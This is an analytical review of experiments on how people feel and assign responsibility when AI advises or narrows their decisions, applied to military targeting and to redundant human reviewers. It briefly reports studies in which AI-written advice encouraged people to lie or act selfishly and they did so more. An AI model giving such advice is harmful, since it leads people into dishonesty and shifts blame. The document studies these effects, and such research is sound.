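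Participants' sense of responsibility appeared to recover when the AI made a mistake. This is encouraging if it also applies to those who followed the bad advice, since they would still have seen the error as theirs. It is less surprising among those who overruled the AI, because they had good reason to see the decision as their own. Either way, the participants could see that something was wrong with the advice. An approver who accepts a plausible but mistaken nomination may learn of the error only after the strike, if at all, and until then nothing prompts her to see the decision as hers rather than the machine's.

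## After following a machine's advice, do people blame themselves less, and do others?

Belgian cadets rated themselves less responsible for their decisions when an AI advised them than when they decided without help. A human adviser might have had the same effect, so experiments that compare advice from a machine with advice from a person are especially useful. Outsiders may blame someone who followed a machine's advice either more or less than she blames herself.

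### When the machine leaves one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a machine narrows a person's choice. The 274 online volunteers who remained after exclusions each oversaw a simulated delivery drone, watching ten short videos of flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. When each video stopped, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. One group could choose any of six actions. For the other groups, an AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI never removed the right action in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had at least one crash to think about.

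Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Those with a single option felt much less responsible than everyone else, while the groups with two, four and six options did not differ detectably from one another. By a standard conversion of the test result, the number of options accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers, which is a large effect.

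People with one option also thought that they had done less to cause the crash and had been less able to foresee it, which was a fair view of their position. People with several options judged their position less accurately. They felt responsible even though no option would have saved the drone on the last flight. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on appearing to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could keep overseers feeling responsible by offering "pseudo-choices" that change nothing.

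Part of the difference may come from the earlier flights. The single-option group nearly always took the right action because the AI offered no other, while the other groups made more mistakes. By the end, many people in those groups had probably crashed drones through their own choices, and they may have had those crashes in mind when they answered.

It is less clear whether participants shifted blame onto the AI. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between groups. In their results, however, they report a significant difference for the AI, though not for the developer, between participants given one option and those given six. This difference is much smaller (about 3 per cent of the variation), and they do not state its direction. If participants with one option blamed the AI more, they were shifting responsibility onto it.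 If not, they felt less responsible for the crash without blaming the AI more.

An officer reviewing a target nomination can only accept or reject it, like participants in the single-option condition, but rejecting it is a real alternative because the nominated building is left standing. Participants with one option rejected it in only about 3 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have rescued the drone. The officer may therefore be closer to the group with two options. How close depends on whether her superiors treat a rejection as a normal outcome.

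### Sharing a decision with a machine or a person

Economists often study selfishness with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another who has no say. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a version in which two parties decided jointly, either two people or a person and a computer. This let them test whether people offload responsibility more easily onto a computer than onto another person. They detected no difference between the two pairings in how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant difference in what people chose.

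*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people lied more for money after reading AI-written advice that encouraged lying. They felt they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same degree whether an AI or a person had written the advice.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, did find a difference, but in the opposite direction from the one Cummings feared. In four online studies with 1,801 people, participants read about an employee who processed bank loans in a team of two, with either a colleague or an AI. An audit then held the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without identifying which member had caused it. Some participants imagined themselves as the employee, and others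 judged the employee.

People who imagined themselves on the team took more responsibility when their partner was an AI rather than a person. The increase was 7 points on a 100-point scale in one study and about 10 in two others, which are small to medium effects (0.24 to 0.52 standard deviations). Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because a human colleague could have acted differently, while an AI works within limits that other people set, so the human working with it has more autonomy. In one study, participants' ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But participants gave both ratings after reading the same story, so they may have rated the human as more autonomous because they already held the human responsible.

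The scale probably exaggerates the effect. Most of the sliders had the human at one end and the partner at the other, so anyone who thought it absurd to blame a machine had to move towards the human. The effect was smallest in the study whose slider covered only the participant's own responsibility, although that study also asked one question instead of three. People on all-human teams clustered near an even split, while those with an AI partner disagreed widely, and some of them must have put most of the responsibility on the AI.

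Participants in these studies only imagined approving a loan, and a person loses nothing by accepting blame for an imagined mistake. The stories also describe the AI as a teammate that shares the work, whereas targeting software proposes targets and an officer approves them. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if the AI had broad delegated authority or if procedures tightly constrained the human. An officer ordered to get through a list of proposed targets before morning may fit that description.

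The machine's status may matter for the same reason. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), people worked on a joint task with a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot, presented as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reports that these participants felt more responsible with robot subordinates and peers than with robot supervisors, and blamed the supervisors more. Soldiers might therefore feel more responsible when their army presents software as an assistant than when it presents the same software as the authority on where the enemy is.

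### Letting a machine carry out a selfish choice

Questionnaires record what people are willing to say about themselves. Experiments can also test whether people go out of their way to involve a machine when they are about to do something they might feel bad about. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided 10 dollars between themselves and a recipient. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision, which then completed the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent did so anyway, and they gave significantly less money than people who acted alone.

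People who had already chosen to be selfish might also have preferred using ChatGPT, so the lower gifts do not by themselves show that the AI eased anyone's conscience. Two other results make that explanation more plausible. People with a generous disposition, who should find it more uncomfortable to keep the money, were more likely to involve the AI, and so were people who attributed more responsibility to it. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT under the same rules, to separate the effect of an apparent agent from the effect of automation alone.

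Leib and colleagues describe experiments by Köbis and others (2024) on cheating, in which people who could lie for profit were more dishonest when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they decided for themselves. They cheated much less if they had to write explicit rules for the AI than if they only set a goal or selected the data it would learn from. A goal such as maximising profit lets a person benefit from a lie without having to tell the machine to lie, which an explicit rule would require.

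This may be the most useful finding here for military software, because commanders also set goals and thresholds. An officer who asks a system for more targets has not asked it to list civilians, though that may be the predictable result. But the experiments measured dishonesty, and people may delegate a lie to avoid suspicion as well as guilt. Participants in the money games also wanted the selfish outcome from the start, while an approver who believes that a building is a command post doesn't have that reason to shift blame to the software.

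### How observers judge the person who decided

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people to judge a decision much like a strike approval. A drone pilot could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. In other versions, an autonomous drone or an AI made the decision. As Gall and Stanton summarise the result, people blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either choice. Malle and colleagues think people see a human pilot as part of a military hierarchy, which can justify a launch, and don't readily see a machine that way.

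If the public and the press judge real officers like this, an officer has more to fear from wrongly rejecting a target than from wrongly approving one. That would encourage officers to approve targets even when they feel entirely responsible. But the pilot in the story was not following a machine's recommendation, and the results for machines come from a self-selected group, because 28 per cent of respondents were not comfortable morally judging the AI and 49 per cent were not comfortable judging the drone.

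Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, looked further up the hierarchy. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory. On the way, the pilot bombs a column of soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system capable of making its own decisions. People held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States and 1.22 in Germany, with Japan in between. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. (In one later passage, Kneer and Christen describe the general as partly excused, which contradicts their own results.)

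The combined total for the pilot and the general did not differ detectably between the human and AI versions. People seem to have moved responsibility up the chain of command when a machine committed the crime. This suggests that an officer who relies on a targeting machine can't count on outsiders to accept "the machine did it" as an excuse. But the general had ordered a lawful attack and the AI departed from that order on its own, while an officer who approves a machine's recommendation consents to the specific strike that kills the wrong people. Outsiders would probably judge that officer more harshly than the general, although the study did not test this.

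Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found a result that seems to conflict with this. In their laboratory experiment, people who delegated a task escaped punishment more easily when they delegated it to a machine than to another person. Kneer and Christen regard the two studies as consistent because, in theirs, the general who sent the AI was still judged less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. But that compares delegating with doing the killing oneself, and when the comparison is between delegating to an AI and delegating to a person, the two studies' results are opposite. One difference is that Feier and colleagues measured punishment while Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, and people don't always punish in proportion to the responsibility they assign.

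The 2025 experiment by Leib and colleagues measured both. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, that encouraged one of the choices. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. The evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. The researchers selected a tenth of the evaluators and paid them 4 pence a point.

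Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. When the person had followed selfish advice, they spent about 4.3, a fifth less, so the advice partly excused the choice. Advice from an AI excused it as much as advice from a human. This is stronger evidence of equality than most null results, because the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point in either direction. When the person had ignored good advice, evaluators spent more, about 6 points.

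When the evaluators divided responsibility on a 100-point scale, they assigned slightly more to human advisers than to AI advisers. If someone had followed selfish advice, a human adviser received 38 points and an AI adviser 36, with the rest going to the person who made the decision. When the advice was generous, the gap was about 2.5 points. These differences explain well under 1 per cent of the variation (a partial eta squared of 0.002 to 0.004), and Leib and colleagues treat the measure as exploratory. Still, the differences are in the same direction as those in the bank-loan studies, where people held a human more responsible if his partner was an AI.

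The punishments involved real money, but the sums were small. For a selfish choice made without advice, evaluators spent about 22 pence on average to take about 65 pence from the decision-maker, whose offence was keeping money from a charity. Evaluators knew which option the adviser had recommended, but not what the advice contained. Someone judging an officer after an air strike would want to know how convincing the machine's target nomination was, and might be far less forgiving if its weaknesses were plain on the screen.

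### Less blame than someone alone, more than someone with a colleague

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people online also held a driver less responsible for a crash if the car's AI assistant had been active. The assistant only gave warnings and recommendations, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the driver 28 points lower on a 200-point responsibility scale when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, a medium effect of 0.54 standard deviations. They rated the AI 47 points higher when it was active, although they also described it as a tool. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI.

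Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people a similar story about a warning device without AI and found no significant effect. They conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. Responsibility ratings for the AI rose sharply when it was active and those for the ordinary device did not, which supports their conclusion about the devices. The evidence about the driver is weaker, because his responsibility still fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. That is not clearly different from the 28-point fall with the AI, and this study was smaller, so it was less able to detect a change. People may hold drivers somewhat less responsible whenever a device was supposed to help them.

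This result doesn't necessarily contradict Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that people hold a human more responsible when an AI is involved. Longin and colleagues compared an AI's help with no help, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. Both findings can be true if observers blame a person most when she acts alone, somewhat less when a machine helped her, and least when another person did. The small gap between human and AI advisers in Leib and colleagues' responsibility ratings fits this order. But their evaluators punished people equally after human and AI advice, which doesn't fit it, and the experiment by Feier and colleagues goes against it.

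If the order holds, replacing an analyst with software would slightly increase the blame on the approver, and giving software to an approver who used to work alone would reduce it. The order is tentative, though, because no single study here tested all three arrangements with people who had caused serious harm.

### How much blame does the AI get?

When people hold a person less responsible, they do not necessarily hold the machine more responsible, and when they can choose among many parties, they assign little responsibility to the machine. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 180 people online stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Asked to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility, participants on average assigned about 8 per cent to the AI, 40 to its programmer, 35 to the company and 17 to the government.

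People blamed the AI more if they thought it had something like a mind. To test whether this belief causes the blame, Joo ran an experiment with 101 people and told some of them that the AI was called Tony, was "a fun-loving guy" and played the guitar. Participants gave Tony 10 per cent of the responsibility for showing violent videos to a small child, compared with 6 per cent for an AI without these traits. The company's share was 23 per cent with Tony and 29 per cent with the other AI. Joo interprets this as a sign that companies could use a human-like AI as a scapegoat.

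The evidence for scapegoating is weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and the company's result would not reach the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. In another experiment, participants rated each party separately instead of dividing up 100 per cent of the blame. The AI with human traits again got more blame, but nobody else got less. When blame must total 100 per cent, giving more to one party means taking it from another, even if the participant doesn't think the others are less guilty. The same caution applies to the sliders in the bank-loan and advice studies.

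Gall and Stanton had 31 volunteers play 24 rounds of an air-traffic game in which an AI teammate recommended routes past enemy fire, with error rates of 10 per cent. After each round, the volunteers rated how far the teammate was to blame for the team's errors, from 1 to 7. The average was about 2.7 after easy rounds and 3.7 after hard ones. Players therefore tended not to put most of the blame on the AI, but they blamed it more when the task was harder, which could be an excuse or a fair response to worse results.

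The teammates also wore one, two or three stars to show military rank, and players blamed a human-like AI more when it wore three stars than when it wore one. But Gall and Stanton found no difference in how much players regarded higher- and lower-ranking teammates as leaders, so it is unclear what the stars conveyed. Players accepted only about a fifth of the recommendations and ignored, rejected or overrode the rest. They may have given low blame ratings partly because they had usually made the decisions themselves.

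### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it at the operator's expense. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recover from the stall. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand, then returned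 control to them in an emergency, when they were least prepared to use it.

The pilots did make mistakes, which is compatible with Elish's argument because she questions how much control they had. But it is hard to tell from one accident whether people blamed them too much, because that requires an independent measure of how much blame they deserved. French investigators also named the sensors and the crew's training among the causes, so not all the blame fell on the pilots. Elish chose her cases to explain a pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

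Experiments support part of the crumple zone idea. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. Longin and colleagues likewise found that the driver bore much more responsibility than the AI. But a human could get more blame simply because machines are poor candidates for it. To demonstrate a crumple zone, an experimenter would have to reduce the human's control step by step, for example by shortening the time to intervene, and show that blame fell by less than control did.

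An approver could easily feel little responsibility for a strike and later be blamed for it. Suppose that he has a minute for each nomination and can't see why the software chose the building. When he approves the strike, he may feel that the software made the decision (the moral buffer). If a family dies, others may still blame him (the crumple zone), because his superiors can point to his approval and the manufacturer can say that a human made the decision.

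### Felt and ascribed responsibility side by side

Only one of these sets of experiments directly compares self-blame with blame for someone else. In a study with 601 people, Nyilasy and colleagues asked some participants to imagine that they had worked with the AI and others to judge "Jo", who had. On the 100-point scale, people gave themselves 56 points and Jo 64. When the partner was a human colleague, they gave themselves 45 and Jo 55. People were 8 to 10 points more lenient with themselves, and the gap was not detectably wider with the AI.

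Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, concluded that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. Joo adds that their results, like hers, depended on whether the scale required blame to sum to a fixed total. If Dong and Bocian are right, people who use a machine feel less responsible than others hold them to be. An officer would think the software had decided, while outsiders would think he had.

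The table covers the responsibility of the person who decided, delegated or supervised, and "higher" and "lower" refer to that person. Where the stakes were imaginary, "felt" means what people expected to feel.

| Study | People and stakes | Comparison | Felt responsibility | Ascribed responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | 274 online, simulated drone | One option or several | Much lower with one option (about 36% of variation) | Not measured |
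| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Players dividing money | Computer or human partner | No detectable difference | Not measured |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | 1,801 online, imagined bank loans | AI or human teammate | Higher with AI (0.24 to 0.52 SD) | Higher with AI (0.40 to 0.71 SD) |
| Malle and colleagues | Survey respondents, imagined strike | Human pilot launches or cancels | Not measured | Lower for launching |
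| Kneer and Christen | 307 online, imagined war crime | General sends AI or human pilot | Not measured | Higher with AI (0.58 to 0.73 SD) |
| Feier and colleagues | Laboratory experiment | Delegating to a machine or a person | Not measured | Less punishment with a machine |
| Leib and colleagues | 633 online, small real payments | Following AI or human advice | Not measured | Very slightly higher with AI (under 1% of variation), equal punishment |
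| Longin and colleagues | 746 online, imagined driving | AI assistant active or inactive, after a crash | Not measured | Lower when active (0.54 SD) |

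## Does adding reviewers make a wrong recommendation more likely to be caught?

Several people usually review a target file before anyone drops a bomb, and armies rely on this to catch mistakes. If the analyst overlooks a family living in the building, the lawyer or the approver may still notice them. But if each reviewer checks less because others are checking too, a long chain of reviewers may catch hardly more errors than a short one.

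### One witness or five

The idea that people hold back when others could act comes from research on emergencies. In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. Later research showed that the story was greatly exaggerated, but it prompted the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One speaker, whose voice was a recording, mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to choke and beg for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people could too. The intercom carried only his voice, so the students couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

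| Onlookers, including the student | Students tested | Reported the seizure before his voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one onlooker reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula for a group of real onlookers, 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the chance that one person reports and *n* is the number of people. By the time the victim's voice cut out, five onlookers would have given him no better chance of help than one. Early on, five would have been worse than one, since after 45 seconds a lone onlooker had about a 50 per cent chance of having helped, while nobody in the largest groups had. Within six minutes, however, 62 per cent of the students in those groups had reported the seizure, so five real onlookers would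 almost certainly have got him help by then.

Darley and Latané attributed the delay to diffusion of responsibility, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. They also suggested that onlookers expect to share the blame for doing nothing, or assume that someone else is already helping. A person can believe that someone else is helping without feeling any less responsible. The students said that knowing about the others had made no difference to what they did. Those who stayed in their rooms were often trembling and asked whether the victim was all right, so indifference doesn't explain their failure to help.

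One variation of the seizure experiment is relevant to the worry that reviewers leave the checking to someone better qualified. In it, the other onlooker said he sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five students who heard this still reported the seizure, but five people are too few to settle the question.

Later research found limits to the bystander effect. *The Bystander-Effect*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants. It confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, examined security-camera recordings of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when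 more people were there. This is compatible with the laboratory results, because the chance that at least one person helps can rise with the size of the crowd even if each person is less likely to help.

People may intervene in a street fight because it is plainly an emergency. A wrong target nomination looks much like a correct one, so reviewers get no such signal. But reviewing is their job, and a passer-by has no comparable duty.

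### What three reviewers should add

Engineers make machines more reliable by installing spare components, which works best if the components fail independently. The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of the wrong nominations she checks. Two equally careful colleagues working independently would each miss 10 per cent of what is left, so one wrong nomination in a thousand would get past all three.

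| Reviewers | Wrong nominations missed |
|---|---|
| One who checks every case | 10% |
| Three who check every case independently | 0.1% |
| Three, of whom the first checks half the cases and the others 30% each, at random | 29% |
| The same three, if they tend to skip the same cases | Up to 52% |

In the third row, the first reviewer catches 45 per cent of the errors (90 per cent of the half she checks) and each of the others catches 27 per cent. The share that all three miss is 0.55 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 29 per cent. Together they miss more errors than one reviewer who carefully checks every case. The last row is worse because reviewers may all skip the nominations that look routine, or those that arrive on a busy night. If the other two check only cases that the first has also checked, half of all cases go unchecked.

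These percentages are invented, but partial checking is plausible because people in a targeting process have different jobs. A lawyer who asks whether the law permits an attack on a command post isn't checking whether the building is a command post, so counting her as a second check on that fact overstates how many people checked it.

Adding reviewers, even careful ones, doesn't help catch errors in information they all rely on. Suppose a fifth of all wrong nominations come from database entries that misidentify a building, and every reviewer looks the building up in that database. However many reviewers there are, they will miss at least that fifth unless one of them consults another source.

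### Two people watching one machine

Several experiments have tested whether a second person helps to catch a machine's mistakes. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether crews are less prone to automation bias than individuals. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment. In it, 144 students worked on a simple flight simulation, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. It failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

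On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Pairs did not do detectably better than individuals on either measure. If each member of a pair had independently missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events, the pair would have missed only about 10 per cent. A gap that large should have been detectable with 48 crews of each kind, so the second person added much less than an independent checker would have.

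This doesn't prove that anyone was loafing. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka recorded the errors but not how often each person looked at the gauges. A co-pilot may have been too busy to look, or may have noticed something and kept quiet.

Another experiment in the same report is one of the few to connect responsibility with checking. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" also made more errors, both by missing events and by following false instructions. But they answered after the task, when someone who had relied heavily on the aid would naturally agree, so the feeling may not have come before the errors.

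*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured checking directly. Thirty-six people ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three tasks at once. In one task, an automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two sets of raw data. Some participants were solely responsible for this task. Others were told that a partner at the next workstation was doing it too, and that only the pair's joint performance counted.

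People working alone fully checked about 112 diagnoses, and those with a partner about 85 each. Between them, the members of a pair fully checked about 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the whole benefit of a second person, but that is too strong for a study of this size. Two people as diligent as the solo workers, checking independently, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so loafing seems to have removed roughly half of the possible gain. The system also never failed during the experiment, so the study measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

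When asked about responsibility, participants with a partner were less inclined to call themselves solely responsible, which was accurate because they shared the task. They checked about a quarter less than the solo workers, but the two groups did not differ detectably in how liable or how motivated they said they felt. The answers were on a four-point scale, which could easily miss a small difference.

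Other studies from the same research group at the Technical University of Berlin did count missed failures. According to Cymek and colleagues, people in an experiment by Domeinski and others (2007) made fewer checks when they believed they were sharing the task, which raised their risk of missing a failure. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a study of 46 people, had a similar result, but the effect was smaller when participants expected feedback on their own performance.

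Cymek (2018) examined this more fully in two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. A loss of that size leaves little benefit from adding a second person. If someone working alone finds 80 per cent of the failures, someone sharing the task would find 60 per cent, and two such people checking independently would find 84 per cent between them. When participants expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

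As in the simulated flight where people had to justify their performance, participants may have checked more to avoid embarrassment rather than because they felt more responsible. The difference may matter little to an army in the short run, since staff would open the raw data either way, but it would matter if they later stopped believing that anyone was looking at their scores.

### Checking after someone else

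A target file usually moves from one person to the next, so later reviewers know what earlier ones concluded. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already checked. The second checker spent less time on it and missed more of the remaining errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. People seem to adjust their effort to how many errors they expect to find, which is sensible but makes them more likely to miss the mistakes a reliable colleague does make.

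In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), the first inspector was a robot. Forty-two students spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received pictures that a robotic arm had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The robot's inspection was simulated, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. For the first three-quarters of the session, the marks correctly identified every defect. In the last quarter, they missed five.

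Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85 per cent), while those who inspected after the robot found 3.3 (66 per cent). Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of each picture with the mouse and spent about the same time on it. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who inspected after the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, the length of time an approver kept a file open would be weak evidence of whether she had checked it.

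This result is open to doubt for two reasons. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The groups also differed in practice, since by the last quarter the solo students had spent over an hour finding defects unaided, while the others had mostly been looking at defects marked with a red square. The others may have been worse at searching because they had done less of it, rather than because they were loafing.

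The robot and a student together also caught more defects than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students added 3.3, so together they caught about 98 per cent, provided the students left the correct marks in place. People working alone caught about 80 per cent. A reviewer who becomes less careful when working with a good machine can therefore still get better results than without it. But a high overall rate is not very reassuring if the few remaining errors are the ones that kill families.

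Cymek's 2024 experiments give more support to adding people. Participants looked for the letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. When second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked, she found no sign of loafing. In the other experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks supposedly left by a reliable partner. They spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with nearly 9 for first inspectors, but didn't differ detectably from people working alone. In the last quarter, when the marks stopped and there were nine letters left to find, solo inspectors found an average of 3.2 and pairs found 6.1.

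That result probably overstates how well pairs perform. The marks were scripted, so second inspectors never saw what their partners had really found, and in the last quarter they saw no marks at all. The two searches were therefore nearly independent, unlike searches in a real handover. Pairs also raised more false alarms (4.3 on average against 1.6 for solo inspectors). In targeting, the equivalent would be rejecting a legitimate target, which commanders may tolerate less than hospitals tolerate an unnecessary second scan.

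Workload may explain why second inspectors checked less in some experiments and not in others. In earlier experiments that Cymek describes, participants had to do two other tasks while inspecting, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less. Pairs still caught more defects than individuals. Participants with only one task did not have this reason to check less. A reviewer with a queue of nominations and calls to answer is closer to the busier group.

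### Double checks in medicine

Hospitals have long used second readers and second signatures, with mixed results. Cymek reviews studies of mammography in which two radiologists read the same X-rays. Some found that pairs detected slightly more cancers than one radiologist, another found no difference, and another found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. In one study, second readers who didn't know the first reader's diagnosis were marginally better at finding cancers than those who did, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort, so they can't show whether second readers looked less closely or the remaining cancers were hard to see.

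In interview studies, nurses and doctors who double-check drug doses described feeling less individual responsibility, making less effort, skipping the check when short of time and deferring to senior colleagues. These accounts suggest that diffusion of responsibility happens in real workplaces, but they don't show how many wrong doses got through because of it.

In breast cancer screening, adding a second reader also doesn't remove the problem that people often miss things they rarely see. Only about three to five in every thousand women screened have the disease. More accurate targeting software would put its reviewers in the same position. If one nomination in 200 were wrong, a reviewer might go days without seeing an error, and so might every later reviewer.

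### Can extra people make a system less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at a nuclear facility can make it less secure, for three reasons. Extra components can introduce a new fault that brings down the whole system, as when one of the added guards is a thief. People may shirk because they know that others are on duty. And those in charge may take greater risks because they think the backup will protect them.

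Sagan illustrated the second reason with a calculation. As Cymek and colleagues report it, each person added to a crew makes individuals about 15 per cent less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The size at which they do worse depends heavily on what the 15 per cent means. Suppose each reviewer would catch 90 per cent of errors alone. If each loses 15 percentage points for every person added, two or three together catch about 94 per cent, four catch 91, and five catch 83. If each addition instead removes 15 per cent of their remaining reliability, the crew does worse than one person only when it reaches eleven people.

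In the chemical-plant experiment, having one partner cut individual checking by about 25 per cent, more than Sagan assumed. But the Berlin experiments compared individuals with pairs, so they don't show whether a third or fourth person reduces effort again or whether most of the loss comes with the first partner. The calculation shows that extra reviewers could do harm, but not that they do so in any actual targeting process.

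His third reason may be the most relevant to commanders. An officer who knows that four people have reviewed each nomination may accept a longer list, set a lower threshold for the software or allow less time per file. The number of mistaken strikes could then rise even if the reviewers were as diligent as before.

### Fewer people, more decisions

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps reportedly used Maven to do with 20 people what had once taken 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) compares the corps's work in 2022 with the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The figures cover the Army's own targeting, mainly with artillery and missiles. The paper describes planning air strikes as considerably more complex, with a cycle that still takes 72 hours.

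If the output was the same, each person on the smaller team handled a hundred times as much of it. A force that strikes 200 targets a day would go from ten people per target to one person for every ten targets. But this comparison counts staff rather than checks. One function of such software is to pass information directly between systems so nobody has to retype it, and many of the 2,000 may have been doing that sort of work. Losing them would not remove anyone who had ever questioned a target, but it would be different if the cuts included analysts who knew a district well or used sources the software doesn't have.

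A smaller staff leaves less room for diffusion of responsibility, but the software now does the first inspection. A person who checks after it is in much the same position as the students who checked after the robot, but with a heavier workload. She may also have less time to check, since Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

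The staffing figures can't show whether 20 people with Maven catch more or fewer wrong targets than 2,000 people did without it. Airports measure something similar by inserting fake images of weapons among the X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners find. An army could plant known errors in target lists used for training and give the same lists to a large staff, a small one and a single approver.

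## What do investigations of mistaken attacks show about checks that nobody made?

Without such tests, most of what we know about checking in real operations comes from inquiries into attacks that went wrong. These inquiries are a skewed sample, because nobody opens one into a strike that a reviewer stopped. They can show how a group let a mistake through, but not how often groups do so. Witnesses also testify knowing how the attack ended, and many have careers to protect.

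Two older attacks, from 1994 and 2010, involved no AI recommendation. They are useful comparisons for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, because a lapse that people also make without such software is weak evidence that the software caused it.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

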